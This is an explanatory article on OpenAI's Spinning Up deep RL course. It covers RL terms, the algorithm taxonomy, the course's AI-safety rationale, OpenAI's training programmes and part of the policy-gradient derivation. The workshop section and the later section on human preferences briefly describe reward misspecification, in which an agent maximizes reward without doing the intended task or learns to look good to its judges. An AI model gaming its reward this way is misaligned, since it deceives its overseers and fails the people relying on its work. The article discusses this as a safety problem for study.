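# OpenAI's Spinning Up in Deep RL: a course in reinforcement learning built for AI safety

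## What Spinning Up is, and the reinforcement learning terms it assumes

Spinning Up in Deep RL is a free self-study course in deep reinforcement learning that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, released on 8 November 2018. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent, usually a computer program, by trial and error, with a numerical reward as the signal. In deep RL, neural networks represent the agent's way of choosing actions, or its estimates of how much reward lies ahead. OpenAI built the course for people who found the field exciting but did not know what to study or how to turn a published algorithm into working code, many of whom had asked how to start contributing to AI safety. The package has five parts, which OpenAI's *Introduction* lists:

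- a short introduction to RL terminology, kinds of algorithms and basic theory, in three chapters;
- an essay on how to grow into an RL research role;
- a list of important papers, sorted by topic;
- a code repository with short, standalone implementations of six algorithms;
- a few exercises to warm up on.

The code first ran on TensorFlow, a neural-network library, and OpenAI added versions for a rival library, PyTorch, in January 2020.

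Josh Achiam wrote most of Spinning Up. According to OpenAI's author page, he was then a research scientist on its safety team and a doctoral student of Pieter Abbeel at UC Berkeley. He had published on safe exploration, the problem of letting an agent experiment without causing harm while it learns. OpenAI thanked 23 people in the launch post, including Abbeel. Achiam's personal site, *Just Josh*, lists his later roles at OpenAI as head of mission alignment and, from February 2026, chief futurist. He has since left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

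In 2018, newcomers to deep RL could find lectures, overviews and code, but by OpenAI's account there was no standard textbook. The essay in OpenAI's *Welcome to Spinning Up in Deep RL!*, the documentation in a single file, opens with links to an RL course from University College London, a deep RL course at Berkeley, the lectures of a Deep RL Bootcamp and a talk by the researcher John Schulman on the practical details of deep RL. Achiam also recommends a long overview by Lilian Weng. Large code libraries were available too, including garage, rllib and OpenAI's own Baselines. Sutton and Barto had written a standard textbook on RL in general, and OpenAI sends readers to its eleventh chapter to learn why some algorithms become unstable. But most knowledge about combining RL with neural networks was in papers and lecture series that took a long time to digest. The papers often left out design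 details, and the libraries wrapped each algorithm in a framework that suited researchers who already understood it.

### The vocabulary, with a pole on a cart

In OpenAI's *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, the essay in the package, Achiam asks learners to get comfortable with states, actions, trajectories, policies, rewards, value functions and action-value functions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of the introduction, defines these terms. In a standard toy problem that illustrates them, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The pole is attached by a hinge with no motor, and the cart runs along a frictionless track. Gym, OpenAI's library of standard RL environments, includes this task as CartPole-v0, and Achiam recommends it for debugging because an agent should learn it quickly. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor,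 gives the exact rules in *Cart Pole*.

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. The cart-pole's state consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. An *observation* is a description of the state that may leave something out. For example, a single photograph would show the position and the angle but neither velocity. OpenAI warns that RL authors often write *s*, for state, where the agent has only an observation.

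An *action* is something the agent can do at a step. Here there are two, a push to the left and a push to the right, each with a fixed force. A robot's actions are usually continuous, and each is a list of real numbers, one for each motor. Some families of algorithms work with only one of these two kinds of action unless they are substantially reworked.

The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in a given state. A deterministic policy, which OpenAI writes as a = μ(s), always gives the same action in the same state. An example is "push towards the side on which the pole leans". A stochastic policy, a ~ π(·|s), gives a probability for each action, and the agent samples an action from those probabilities. In deep RL the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. For the cart-pole, the network takes in the four numbers and outputs two scores, which a function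 called softmax turns into probabilities, say 0.25 for left and 0.75 for right. Continuous actions usually call for a diagonal Gaussian policy. The network outputs a mean for each component of the action, and the agent adds random noise, so that a = μ(s) + σz, where z is standard normal noise and σ sets its spread. The implementations store the logarithm of σ because a logarithm can take any value, while a standard deviation can't be negative.

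A *trajectory*, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt; "episode" and "rollout" mean the same thing. In the cart-pole task, the simulator draws each of the four numbers in the starting state at random between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 steps (500 in the later version, CartPole-v1).

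The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step. The cart-pole pays 1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls. The *return* adds up the rewards of a trajectory, and OpenAI defines it in two ways. The undiscounted return over a fixed number of steps is a plain sum, which for the cart-pole is just the number of steps the pole stayed up. The discounted return multiplies each reward by a power of the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

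R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose another task gives rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and γ is 0.9. The discounted return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62, compared with an undiscounted sum of 3. If the same rewards arrive in the opposite order, the discounted return is 2 + 0 + 0.81 = 2.81, because the largest reward comes first.

OpenAI gives two reasons for discounting. Intuitively, cash now is better than cash later, and mathematically, a sum of infinitely many rewards may have no finite value, whereas a discounted sum converges under reasonable conditions. The choice of γ also affects how much better one agent scores than another. With γ = 0.99, a cart-pole agent that lasts 200 steps has a discounted return of about 86.6, one that lasts 500 steps about 99.3, and one that never drops the pole exactly 100. The second agent's undiscounted return is two and a half times the first's, but its discounted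 return is only about 15% higher. OpenAI acknowledges that practitioners frequently set up an algorithm to optimise the undiscounted return and then use a discount factor when they estimate values.

Both the policy and the environment can involve chance, so the same policy can produce different trajectories on different attempts. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action taken and by the probability that the environment then moves to the next state in the trajectory.

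P(τ|π) = ρ₀(s₀) × Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states and Π means "multiply over all steps". The expected return, J(π), is the average return over trajectories, weighted by these probabilities. The goal of RL is to find the policy that maximizes J(π). Training can change only π, because the environment determines the other factors in the product.

### Value, Q and advantage

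The *value function*, V(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy from then on. The *Q-function* (or action-value function), Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whether or not its policy would have chosen it, and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the difference between the two, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

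Suppose the pole leans a few degrees to the right, and the expected return is 100 after a push to the right, which brings the cart back under the pole, and 60 after a push to the left. If the policy pushes right with probability 0.75, the value of the state is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90. The push to the right then has an advantage of +10, and the push to the left has an advantage of −30. The average advantage, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is always zero because V is the policy's average of Q. An advantage therefore measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state, but not how good the state itself is. The policy-gradient algorithms in the package depend on advantages.

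Values also satisfy the *Bellman equation*: the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state where the agent lands. For the rewards 1, 0 and 2, we can work backwards from the last step, where the value is 2. One step earlier it is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and at the start it is 1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.62, the same figure as before. A learning algorithm can therefore check its estimate for one state against its estimate for the next, without waiting for the episode to end.

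Both functions have optimal versions, V* and Q*, which assume that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Their Bellman equations take the maximum over actions, whereas the ordinary ones average over the actions the policy might choose. Anyone who knew Q* exactly would need no separate policy, since the best action in any state is the one with the highest Q*.

In a side note, OpenAI asks the reader to work out why value functions for the undiscounted return need time as an extra input. They need it because a state's value depends on how many steps remain. In the cart-pole task with a 200-step limit, an upright, motionless pole is worth up to 200 at the start of an episode and exactly 1 when a single step remains, although the four numbers describing the state are identical.

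Papers usually describe all this as a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, transition probabilities and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The four cart-pole numbers have this property, but the position and angle alone would not, since the same position and angle can precede a fall or a recovery.

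### Where the six algorithms fall

*Part 2* of Spinning Up sorts RL algorithms by two design choices: whether the agent has a model of its environment, and what the agent learns.

In reinforcement learning, a *model* is a function that predicts the next state and the reward. Algorithms that use one are *model-based*, and the others are *model-free*. For the cart-pole, an engineer could derive the model from the laws of mechanics. The agent could then simulate many sequences of pushes over the next second, carry out only the first push of the best sequence, and plan again at the next step. This is called model-predictive control. Other methods use a model to improve a learned policy. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, plans by tree search and then trains its network to imitate the moves that the search found. Still others train the agent partly or wholly on experience simulated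 by the model, or let the policy learn when to use a plan.

Among model-free methods, OpenAI distinguishes two main approaches. *Policy optimization* directly adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected return. It is almost always *on-policy*, meaning each update uses only data gathered by the current version of the policy. For example, once a cart-pole agent learns to balance for fifty steps, it must discard its records of falling after ten. *Q-learning* trains a network to approximate Q* by making it satisfy the Bellman equation, then picks the action with the highest estimate. It is almost always *off-policy*, meaning updates can use any recorded step, regardless of its age or how the agent was behaving at the time, because the equation should hold for every step.

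The choice involves a real trade. Policy optimization works on the quantity that the designer cares about, and OpenAI credits this for its stability, but it needs a lot of fresh experience. Q-learning gets more out of each step of experience when it works. Yet a network can come close to satisfying the Bellman equation and still produce a poor policy, and no theorem rules this out. Three of the package's algorithms belong to the first approach, and the other three lie between the two, since they train a policy and a Q-function side by side. OpenAI's *Algorithms* page groups them by the data they use:

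| Algorithm | Data | What it trains | Place in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) | on-policy | stochastic policy, V | policy optimization |
| Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) | on-policy | stochastic policy, V | policy optimization |
| Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) | on-policy | stochastic policy, V | policy optimization |
| Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) | off-policy | deterministic policy, Q | between the two |
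| Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) | off-policy | deterministic policy, Q | between the two |
| Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) | off-policy | stochastic policy, Q | between the two |

OpenAI acknowledges that a tree of this kind is a simplification, because algorithms consist of interchangeable pieces, which a tree represents badly. The textbook chapter *Taxonomy of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* acknowledges that its categories are also a simplification, since most algorithms fit several of them at once.

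The table has no entry for pure Q-learning, which is a little surprising. The best-known example is DQN, the Atari-playing algorithm that, in OpenAI's words, "substantially launched the field of deep RL", and some users asked for it when OpenAI reviewed the package in 2019. OpenAI probably left DQN out because it wanted two lines of development that led up to PPO and SAC. It considered these close to the state of the art in reliability and sample efficiency (how little experience an algorithm needs) among algorithms that learn a policy, and DQN doesn't learn a separate policy.

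Spinning Up also omits model-based methods, and OpenAI's comparison of them with model-free methods gives the reasons. An agent with a model of its environment can learn from much less experience, but it seldom has a true model. If it has to learn one, it may exploit the model's errors and perform well in its own predictions while failing in the real environment, and even a lot of computing time may not fix this. Model-free methods give up the possible savings in experience but are easier to implement and tune, which matters a lot in a course that asks beginners to write the algorithms themselves. OpenAI added that, as of September 2018, model-free methods were also more popular and better tested.

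## Why OpenAI built it: the argument from AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems, especially much more capable future ones, from causing harm that nobody intended. By OpenAI's account, people asked the company about few things as often as how to start contributing to it. The documentation, OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, answers with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

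1. Many people want to contribute to AI safety and don't know how to start.
2. Deep learning in general, and deep RL in particular, will play a central part in the development of powerful AI.
3. Safety methods must therefore be compatible with deep learning and deep RL.
4. The skills needed to make powerful AI safe are scarce, because the field is so new.
5. So people who want to contribute to AI safety should study deep learning and deep RL.

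OpenAI attaches a promise to this conclusion: anyone who becomes an expert on the material can "make a difference on AI safety".

The second premise is a forecast, and language models have since complicated it, although companies now train those with RL too. The argument depends mostly on the third. An engineer could write the cart-pole's rule by hand, as "push towards the side the pole leans", and anyone could check it by reading it. A policy network for the same task may store its rule in several thousand numbers, which nobody can check by reading. A safety method that depends on readable rules is of little use if the powerful systems turn out to be neural networks.

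The fourth premise is unclear about which skills are scarce. OpenAI writes that making advanced AI safe takes a skill set in short supply, and in the next sentence treats that skill set as deep RL by telling readers to study the course. None of the premises shows that safety requires the same skills as deep RL.

The documentation also calls the package a "missing middle step" between general courses in mathematics, programming and deep learning, and the papers and libraries that researchers use. Much of that step is turning theory into code. In theory, the cart-pole agent should maximize J(π), an average over every possible trajectory. A program can run only a limited number of episodes, so the programmer has to decide how many to collect before each update. The programmer must also decide how to treat an episode that the 200-step limit cuts off while the pole is still upright, because an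 agent that treats the cut-off as a fall may underrate a good state. A paper may mention neither decision, and in a large library the code for both may be several files away from the formula. This matters for safety because someone who knows only the theory can't test a safety proposal on a trained agent.

OpenAI had a second audience in mind. It argues that safety needs people from many professions, some unrelated to engineering or computer science, and that all of them must understand the technology well enough to make informed decisions. Several pieces of Spinning Up are meant to meet that need, though OpenAI does not say which. A lawyer or a civil servant could probably learn a fair amount from the definitions and the chapter that sorts the algorithms, but very little from the code. Even the definitions use probability notation, however, and OpenAI lists mathematics, coding and regular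 deep learning as background that a student of deep RL needs. The package seems to suit the first audience much better than the second.

### Two accounts of the same launch

OpenAI's launch post for the course gives a rather different account of its purpose. The post begins with the aim of letting anyone become a skilled practitioner of deep RL. OpenAI wrote that the inspiration came from two training programmes, Scholars and Fellows, in which it had seen people with little or no experience of machine learning quickly become practitioners.

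The documentation and the launch post share a word-for-word sentence about the central roles of deep learning and deep RL in powerful AI. In the documentation, OpenAI uses it to argue that safety methods have to fit this paradigm. In the launch post, OpenAI uses it as a reason to learn a promising technology, then says that deep RL is harder to get into than deep learning.

OpenAI briefly addresses safety further down the post, saying that competence in RL can help people take part in interdisciplinary fields such as AI safety, which call for a mix of RL and other skills. This is much more cautious than the promise in the documentation. OpenAI also mentions requests for guidance from people who wanted to learn RL from scratch, but does not give safety as their reason.

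Some early coverage mentioned safety and some didn't, depending on which text the journalist had used. On launch day, VentureBeat quoted the documentation at length and reported that OpenAI hoped to make progress towards safe AI by involving people from beyond computer science. Packt, a publisher of programming books, summarized the launch post a day later and did not mention safety.

Both accounts can be true. OpenAI was already teaching beginners, and Achiam belonged to its safety team. But the two accounts imply different tests of success. If the aim was to produce practitioners, the course succeeds whenever a reader learns to implement PPO. If it was to help AI safety, success depends on how many of those readers go on to do safety work and how well the course prepared them for it.

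In the launch post, OpenAI links the course to its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, and cites its commitment to "create a global community working together to address AGI's global challenges". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Right after this commitment in the Charter, OpenAI promises to provide public goods that help society on the way to AGI. A free course fits that promise better than the commitment to build a community, because people can download the code and study alone.

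In the documentation, OpenAI instead appeals to its mission, which it divides into developing AGI safely and distributing the benefits of AI broadly. It claims that teaching serves the second goal when it helps people understand what AI is and how it works. That may be true, but it would justify any clear introduction to AI without giving a reason to teach deep RL in particular.

Both texts also serve as recruitment. The documentation appeals to people interested in "helping us", and the launch post invites readers to apply for a job. The Charter clause refers to a global community, but the most direct route from the course into research led to OpenAI.

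### Scholars, Fellows and the workshop

OpenAI openly used the Fellows programme to hire. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) offered a paid six-month apprenticeship to people who wanted to become AI researchers but had no formal background in the field. Fellows would spend two months on a curriculum and a research proposal, then four months on the proposed project with a mentor. OpenAI would take at most six fellows and give priority to applicants who could join full-time afterwards.

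When OpenAI (2018) announced its Scholars programme, the stated aim was instead to increase diversity in the field at large, on the grounds that advanced AI should benefit everyone. OpenAI offered six to ten people from underrepresented groups $7,500 a month for three months to study deep learning full-time. Each would have a mentor for at least an hour a week, write a weekly blog post and finish an open-source project. OpenAI hoped that some Scholars would join the company, but it did not ask for an interest in safety.

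These programmes are weaker evidence for a course aimed at "anyone" than the launch post suggests. After the first cohort of eight Scholars finished, OpenAI remarked on how quickly *experienced software developers* could become machine learning practitioners. The Fellows of early 2018 were new to machine learning and included people from genetics, physics and theoretical computer science. Most had considerable technical training, and all had mentors. Someone who works through Spinning Up alone may have neither that training nor a mentor.

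OpenAI made the course part of the curriculum for the 2019 cohorts of both programmes. It chose eight Scholars from 550 applicants (OpenAI, 2019) and had scheduled their cohort to start on 1 February 2019. At least two of the Scholars' projects used RL, one for robotic manipulation and the other for sentiment analysis.

The next day OpenAI held a workshop on the course at its San Francisco office. Achiam's review of the day, OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2019), records more than 500 applications, about 90 people attending in person and nearly 300 more watching the livestream. Some came from medicine and education, although the launch post had described the ideal participant as someone with software engineering experience who had tinkered with machine learning.

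The morning consisted of three hours of talks. Achiam explained the foundations of RL, and his colleague Matthias Plappert described how OpenAI had trained a robot hand in simulation to handle real objects. Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team and later co-founded its rival Anthropic, spoke about safety. He said the central problem is that it is hard to specify correctly what an agent should do. A designer can easily reward behaviour that differs from what they wanted, and with a very powerful agent the mistake could be dangerous. The cart-pole shows a harmless version. If the designer wants the cart to carry the pole to the right-hand end of the track, but gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, the agent can earn the maximum reward without going anywhere. Amodei also presented work by OpenAI and DeepMind in which the agent's reward function is learned from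 people's preferences rather than written by hand.

In the afternoon, participants worked on projects and could attend three breakout sessions, which were the highlight. One introduced TensorFlow, and another was a question-and-answer session on RL research. In the third, Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI walked the group through an implementation of DQN, a well-known algorithm that the package leaves out. Safety had one talk in the morning and no breakout session, although participants could have raised it with the volunteers, who included Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

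The review discusses what a free course can do more frankly than the launch post. Achiam names three ingredients of learning: a flexible curriculum, mentorship, and projects at the right level. He writes that a curriculum is fairly easy to share with many people, but that there was no obvious way to do the same with mentorship and project guidance. OpenAI tried to solve this with workshops. Participants praised the individual help, but many did not know what to work on or ran out of time, and some asked for a second day. Achiam concluded that one day was too short for project work.

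OpenAI had planned a similar workshop on deep RL with CHAI for early 2019. In the launch post, it called this its first partnership and hoped for many more. At the end of February the company was still planning the event and expected to announce it soon, but it probably never took place. Achiam's list of events, *Stuff I’ve Done*, includes the workshop at OpenAI but none with CHAI, and the support history in the documentation mentions neither workshop. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, by the centre's director, Russell (2020), describes its annual workshops and many conference events that its members helped to organize, but no deep RL workshop with OpenAI.

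### What became of the programmes

The Fellows programme worked as OpenAI had intended, with all six members of the autumn 2018 class becoming full-time technical staff. OpenAI (2019) reported this in May 2019, when it was accepting applications for another round.

The Scholars programme continued for longer. For the 2020 class, OpenAI raised the stipend to $8,500 a month, lengthened the programme to four months and began requiring two years of software engineering experience (OpenAI, 2019). The 2021 class, the last before OpenAI replaced the programme, had nine members and ran for six months.

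OpenAI then merged Scholars and Fellows into the OpenAI Residency, a six-month salaried position whose first cohort began in April 2022. In its announcement, OpenAI said the new programme would move away from "curriculum-based learning" and have residents work on active projects alongside its teams. This change ended the arrangement for which the company had adapted Spinning Up. It was also consistent with the experience of the workshop, where participants had valued the help from experts and wanted more guidance on projects.

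OpenAI continued to recruit through training programmes after the curriculum ended. Over three years, it had hired more than 20 people full-time from its mentorship programmes, or one in six of its technical staff. At an information session that OpenAI (2025) posted online, Jackie Hehir, who runs the Residency, said that it had between 10 and 20 residents at any time. The Residency has no formal educational requirement, but it holds applicants to the same technical standard as permanent staff and tests their mathematics and coding. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) presented the programme as a way to find researchers outside an industry where companies were bidding enormous sums for established ones. The Residency was still advertising for new residents at the end of 2025, according to Opportunity Desk (2025).

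In 2026 OpenAI launched a pilot programme specifically for safety training, a fellowship that gives outside researchers a stipend, computing resources and mentorship. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that fellows get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to internal systems, and must produce a substantial piece of work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Unlike participants in the Residency, who join OpenAI's research teams as employees, fellows remain outside the company.

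### Is skill in deep RL enough?

If safety methods have to work on deep RL systems, the people who build and test them need to understand deep RL, but that understanding doesn't guarantee that they can come up with such methods. The premises support the launch post's cautious claim that RL can help, but not the promise in the documentation.

The work on human preferences that Amodei described has two parts. Researchers first ask people to compare examples of an agent's behaviour and fit a reward function to their answers. They then train the agent on that reward with an ordinary RL algorithm. Spinning Up is excellent preparation for the second part, but all six of its algorithms get the reward from the environment, and none of its code learns a reward function. A graduate of the course would still have to learn how to collect the comparisons, how many to ask for, and how to notice when an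 agent has learned to look good to its judges without doing the task.

CHAI's research shows how much the need for deep RL varies within AI safety. At one extreme, Adam Gleave and colleagues needed the skills Spinning Up teaches for their work on adversarial policies. They used PPO to train an opponent to find weaknesses in simulated robots, and exposed serious failures in controllers that had seemed robust under other tests. CHAI's work on the "off-switch game" needs much less deep RL, because it is a mathematical analysis of when a machine that is unsure what people want will let them turn it off. At the other extreme, Andrew Critch used mathematical logic to prove that two programs able to inspect each other can reach stable cooperation. The four teachers of CHAI's spring 2020 graduate course on the foundations of beneficial AI included two philosophers and an economist.

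CHAI is only one centre, and its mix of topics reflects Russell's interests, but OpenAI's own requirements have broadened too. The 2026 fellowship is open to social scientists and to specialists in cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction. OpenAI lists safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents among the fellowship's priority areas, but does not name RL. A fellow might well use RL, but OpenAI no longer presents it as the natural place to start.

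Russell's work also suggests a more basic worry about the course, though he doesn't discuss the course himself. He argues that most AI research follows a "standard model" in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that its designers have specified completely and correctly. He regards this assumption as the source of the safety problem. In the alternative that CHAI is developing, the machine tries to help people get what they want, is uncertain what that is, and treats their behaviour as evidence. Spinning Up teaches a pure form of the standard model, in which the designer supplies a reward function and the agent maximizes the return, so a student could master every algorithm in the package without asking whether the reward was the right one.

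I would not count this heavily against the course, if only because CHAI's alternative uses much of the same mathematics. Its "assistance games" extend the setting of states, actions and rewards by adding a human player whose preferences the machine does not know. Someone who wants to change the standard model has to learn it first. But a course for safety researchers could easily have included material on this worry, such as an exercise in which the agent earns a high return by doing something its designer plainly did not want. Students write and debug parts of algorithms in the package's exercises, none of which deals with a safety problem.

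### The objection that the course speeds up capabilities

Anyone who can train an agent to behave safely can also train one to be more capable, and OpenAI cannot control what readers of a free course do with their skills. If advances in AI capabilities bring danger closer, a course that mostly produces skilled practitioners might do more harm than good.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika describe this concern in general terms in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They argue that safety research should improve safety relative to general capabilities and avoid advancing capabilities as a side effect. They were writing about research projects, but the same standard could apply to a training programme.

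OpenAI's programmes give the objection some support. The projects OpenAI describes from its first Fellows include a study of the trade-off between experience and training time and another on making a class of generative models easier to scale. Both are general machine learning research. OpenAI's published list of 2020 Scholars' projects has seven entries. Two are about making RL agents learn better, and three are about language models or language processing, including one on inputs that disrupt them. One is about predicting epileptic seizures, and one measures how far people can interpret models trained on a video game. On a generous reading, two of the seven are close to safety research. OpenAI (2021) lists AI safety as one of eight topics for the 2021 class, alongside topics such as scaling laws and generative modelling.

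OpenAI's Charter also states that the company must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy on safety and policy alone would not be enough. At a 2019 event that Girl Geek X transcribed, Ashley Pilipiszyn of OpenAI divided the company's research into capabilities, safety and policy. A new employee who had learned deep RL from Spinning Up would have been useful in capabilities or safety research.

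The reply is that safety researchers need the same skills, as the work on human preferences and on adversarial policies shows. OpenAI later made a broader version of this point in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it called the separation of safety from capabilities a "false dichotomy" and said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But it also said that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress. That concedes a good part of what Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for and provides a standard for judging the course.

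An example with invented numbers shows how the standard works. Suppose a field has 10,000 people working on capabilities and 100 on safety, and a course adds 200 to capabilities and 20 to safety. Only one newcomer in eleven works on safety, but the safety group has grown by 20% and the capabilities group by 2%, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers has improved from 100:1 to 85:1. The course improves the ratio as long as the share of newcomers who choose safety exceeds the share already in the field, which here is just under 1%. When safety is a very small part of the field, a course can therefore meet the standard even if it mainly trains people who work on other things.

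Someone who cares about speed could still object. If the main danger is that powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, 200 additional capabilities researchers may shorten the time available by more than 20 safety researchers can make up. No one can put real numbers into the calculation either, because OpenAI's reviews of the package and the workshop contain no count of learners who went into safety.

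The course probably had little effect on capabilities. Lectures from Berkeley and University College London were already free, and a determined engineer could have learned the same algorithms from them, though with more trouble. Some future safety researchers would also have managed without Spinning Up, so it deserves less credit for helping safety. The objection applies more strongly to the hiring that OpenAI attached to its teaching, since free lectures couldn't offer a place on a leading research team. The Residency announcement quotes three former trainees: a software engineer on the Applied AI team, the manager of the Multimodal team, and a researcher about to join the Alignment team, which worked on making AI systems do what people intend.

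## The policy gradient, derived as the course derives it, and Vanilla Policy Gradient

An untrained cart-pole agent has random parameters θ and soon drops the pole. To improve it, a training program has to know how a small change in each parameter would change the expected return J(π). These slopes, one for each parameter, form the *gradient* of J, written ∇J. A program that knows the gradient can take a small step uphill:

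θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α∇J(π)

Here k counts the updates and α, the learning rate, sets the step size. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the last chapter of the introduction, derives a formula for ∇J that a program can compute from recorded episodes. Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG), the simplest algorithm in the package, does little more than apply this formula. OpenAI traces VPG's core elements to the late 1980s and early 1990s, well before deep RL, but students still commonly start with them. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) introduce policy gradients as that course's first "online" RL algorithm, meaning the first to gather new data with the policy it is training.

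The gradient of J(π) is hard to compute because J(π) depends on the environment as well as the policy. Changing a parameter changes the pushes, which change the cart's path, but a model-free agent has no equations for the cart to calculate that effect. A few lines of calculus remove the need for those equations.

### The derivation

OpenAI takes R(τ) to be the undiscounted return of an episode that runs from step 0 to step T. The derivation for discounted returns is almost the same.

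1. The expected return is an average over all possible trajectories, J(π) = Σ P(τ|θ) R(τ). P(τ|θ) is the probability of trajectory τ when the policy has parameters θ, and Σ means "add up over all trajectories". (OpenAI writes an integral, because states can vary continuously.)

2. The return of any given trajectory is a fixed number, so only its probability changes with θ. The gradient is therefore ∇J = Σ ∇P(τ|θ) R(τ). This is not yet useful. The terms no longer contain a probability as a weight, so a program can't estimate the sum by running episodes and averaging the results.

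3. The *log-derivative trick* puts the probability back. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so by the chain rule ∇log P = ∇P / P, which rearranges to ∇P = P ∇log P. Substituting this gives ∇J = Σ P(τ|θ) ∇log P(τ|θ) R(τ), which is an average over trajectories again.

4. The probability of a trajectory is a long product, and the logarithm turns it into a sum: log P(τ|θ) = log ρ₀(s₀) + Σ [log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) + log π(aₜ|sₜ)], with one bracket for each step t. The starting distribution ρ₀ and the transition probabilities P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) belong to the environment and don't contain θ. Their gradients are zero, which leaves ∇log P(τ|θ) = Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ).

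The result is the simplest form of the policy gradient, where E means the average over trajectories that the current policy produces:

∇J(π) = E[ Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) R(τ) ]

The physics of the cart still influences which trajectories occur, but nobody has to differentiate it or even know it. The agent only needs to run N episodes and average over them:

ĝ = (1/N) Σ Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) R(τ)

The outer sum runs over the recorded episodes and the inner one over the steps in each. The hat on g means it is an estimate. A neural-network library can compute ∇log π, and the environment supplies the rewards.

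Each ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely in that state, and the return sets how far to move. An episode with a return of 200 therefore reinforces its actions ten times as strongly as one with a return of 20. The method is on-policy because the formula averages over trajectories from the current policy, and episodes from an older version would estimate a different average.

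### The lemma

The simplest formula is correct on average, but very noisy. Two improvements depend on a result that OpenAI names the *Expected Grad-Log-Prob lemma*, because the chapter's author knew of no standard name for it. For any probability distribution P with adjustable parameters, if x follows that distribution, then

E[ ∇log P(x) ] = 0

The proof starts from the fact that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The gradient of their sum is therefore zero, Σ ∇P(x) = 0. The log-derivative trick turns this into Σ P(x) ∇log P(x) = 0, which is the lemma.

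Take a cart-pole policy that pushes right with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3. Softmax computes these probabilities by raising *e* to each of the network's two scores and dividing by the total. If the score for "right" rises slightly, the log-probability of a push to the right rises at the rate 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the log-probability of a push to the left falls at the rate 0.7. Weighted by how often the policy takes each action, the two rates average to

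0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The common action gets a small derivative and the rare one a large derivative, and they average to exactly zero over many draws. Multiplying both by the same number keeps the average at zero. A program can therefore add any quantity that does not depend on the action to the number multiplying each derivative, or subtract it, without changing the expected gradient.

### Reward-to-go

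The simplest formula weights each action in an episode by the whole return R(τ), which includes rewards that arrived before the action. Suppose an episode has two steps, with a reward of 5 after the first action and 1 after the second. Both actions get a weight of 6, although the second could not have affected the reward of 5.

The *reward-to-go* from step t counts only the rewards from that step onwards. Under this rule the first action keeps its weight of 6, because both rewards came after it, and the second gets a weight of 1. The policy gradient becomes

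∇J(π) = E[ Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) R̂ₜ ], with R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves that this formula has the same average as the first one. The reward of 5 is already fixed when the agent chooses its second action. It multiplies the derivatives of both possible actions equally, so by the lemma its average contribution is zero. In the example with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the old reward contributes 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 when the agent pushes right and 5 × −0.7 = −3.5 when it pushes left. These contributions average out over many episodes, but each one moves the parameters in a random direction. On the 181st step of a cart-pole episode, the total return includes 180 points from earlier steps, which add only noise.

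The same argument does not remove later rewards, which would leave nothing to learn from, because a later reward depends on the action. OpenAI illustrates this with someone who decides each morning, with even odds, whether to jog or go to work early. What happened the day before doesn't change those odds. But if we know that the person went to work early, the probability that they jogged is zero. Similarly, a later reward carries information about which action the agent took. Given that reward, the two possible actions no longer occur with the policy's probabilities, so the lemma does not apply.

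The reward-to-go improvement adds one short function to OpenAI's 128-line example program for the simplest policy gradient and changes two lines. The function works backwards from the end of the episode, adding each step's reward to the total for the step after it.

### State baselines and the advantage

Earlier rewards are one example of a quantity that does not depend on the current action. A *state baseline* b(s), which can be any function of the state, is another. The lemma allows a program to subtract it from the reward-to-go:

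∇J(π) = E[ Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) (R̂ₜ − b(sₜ)) ]

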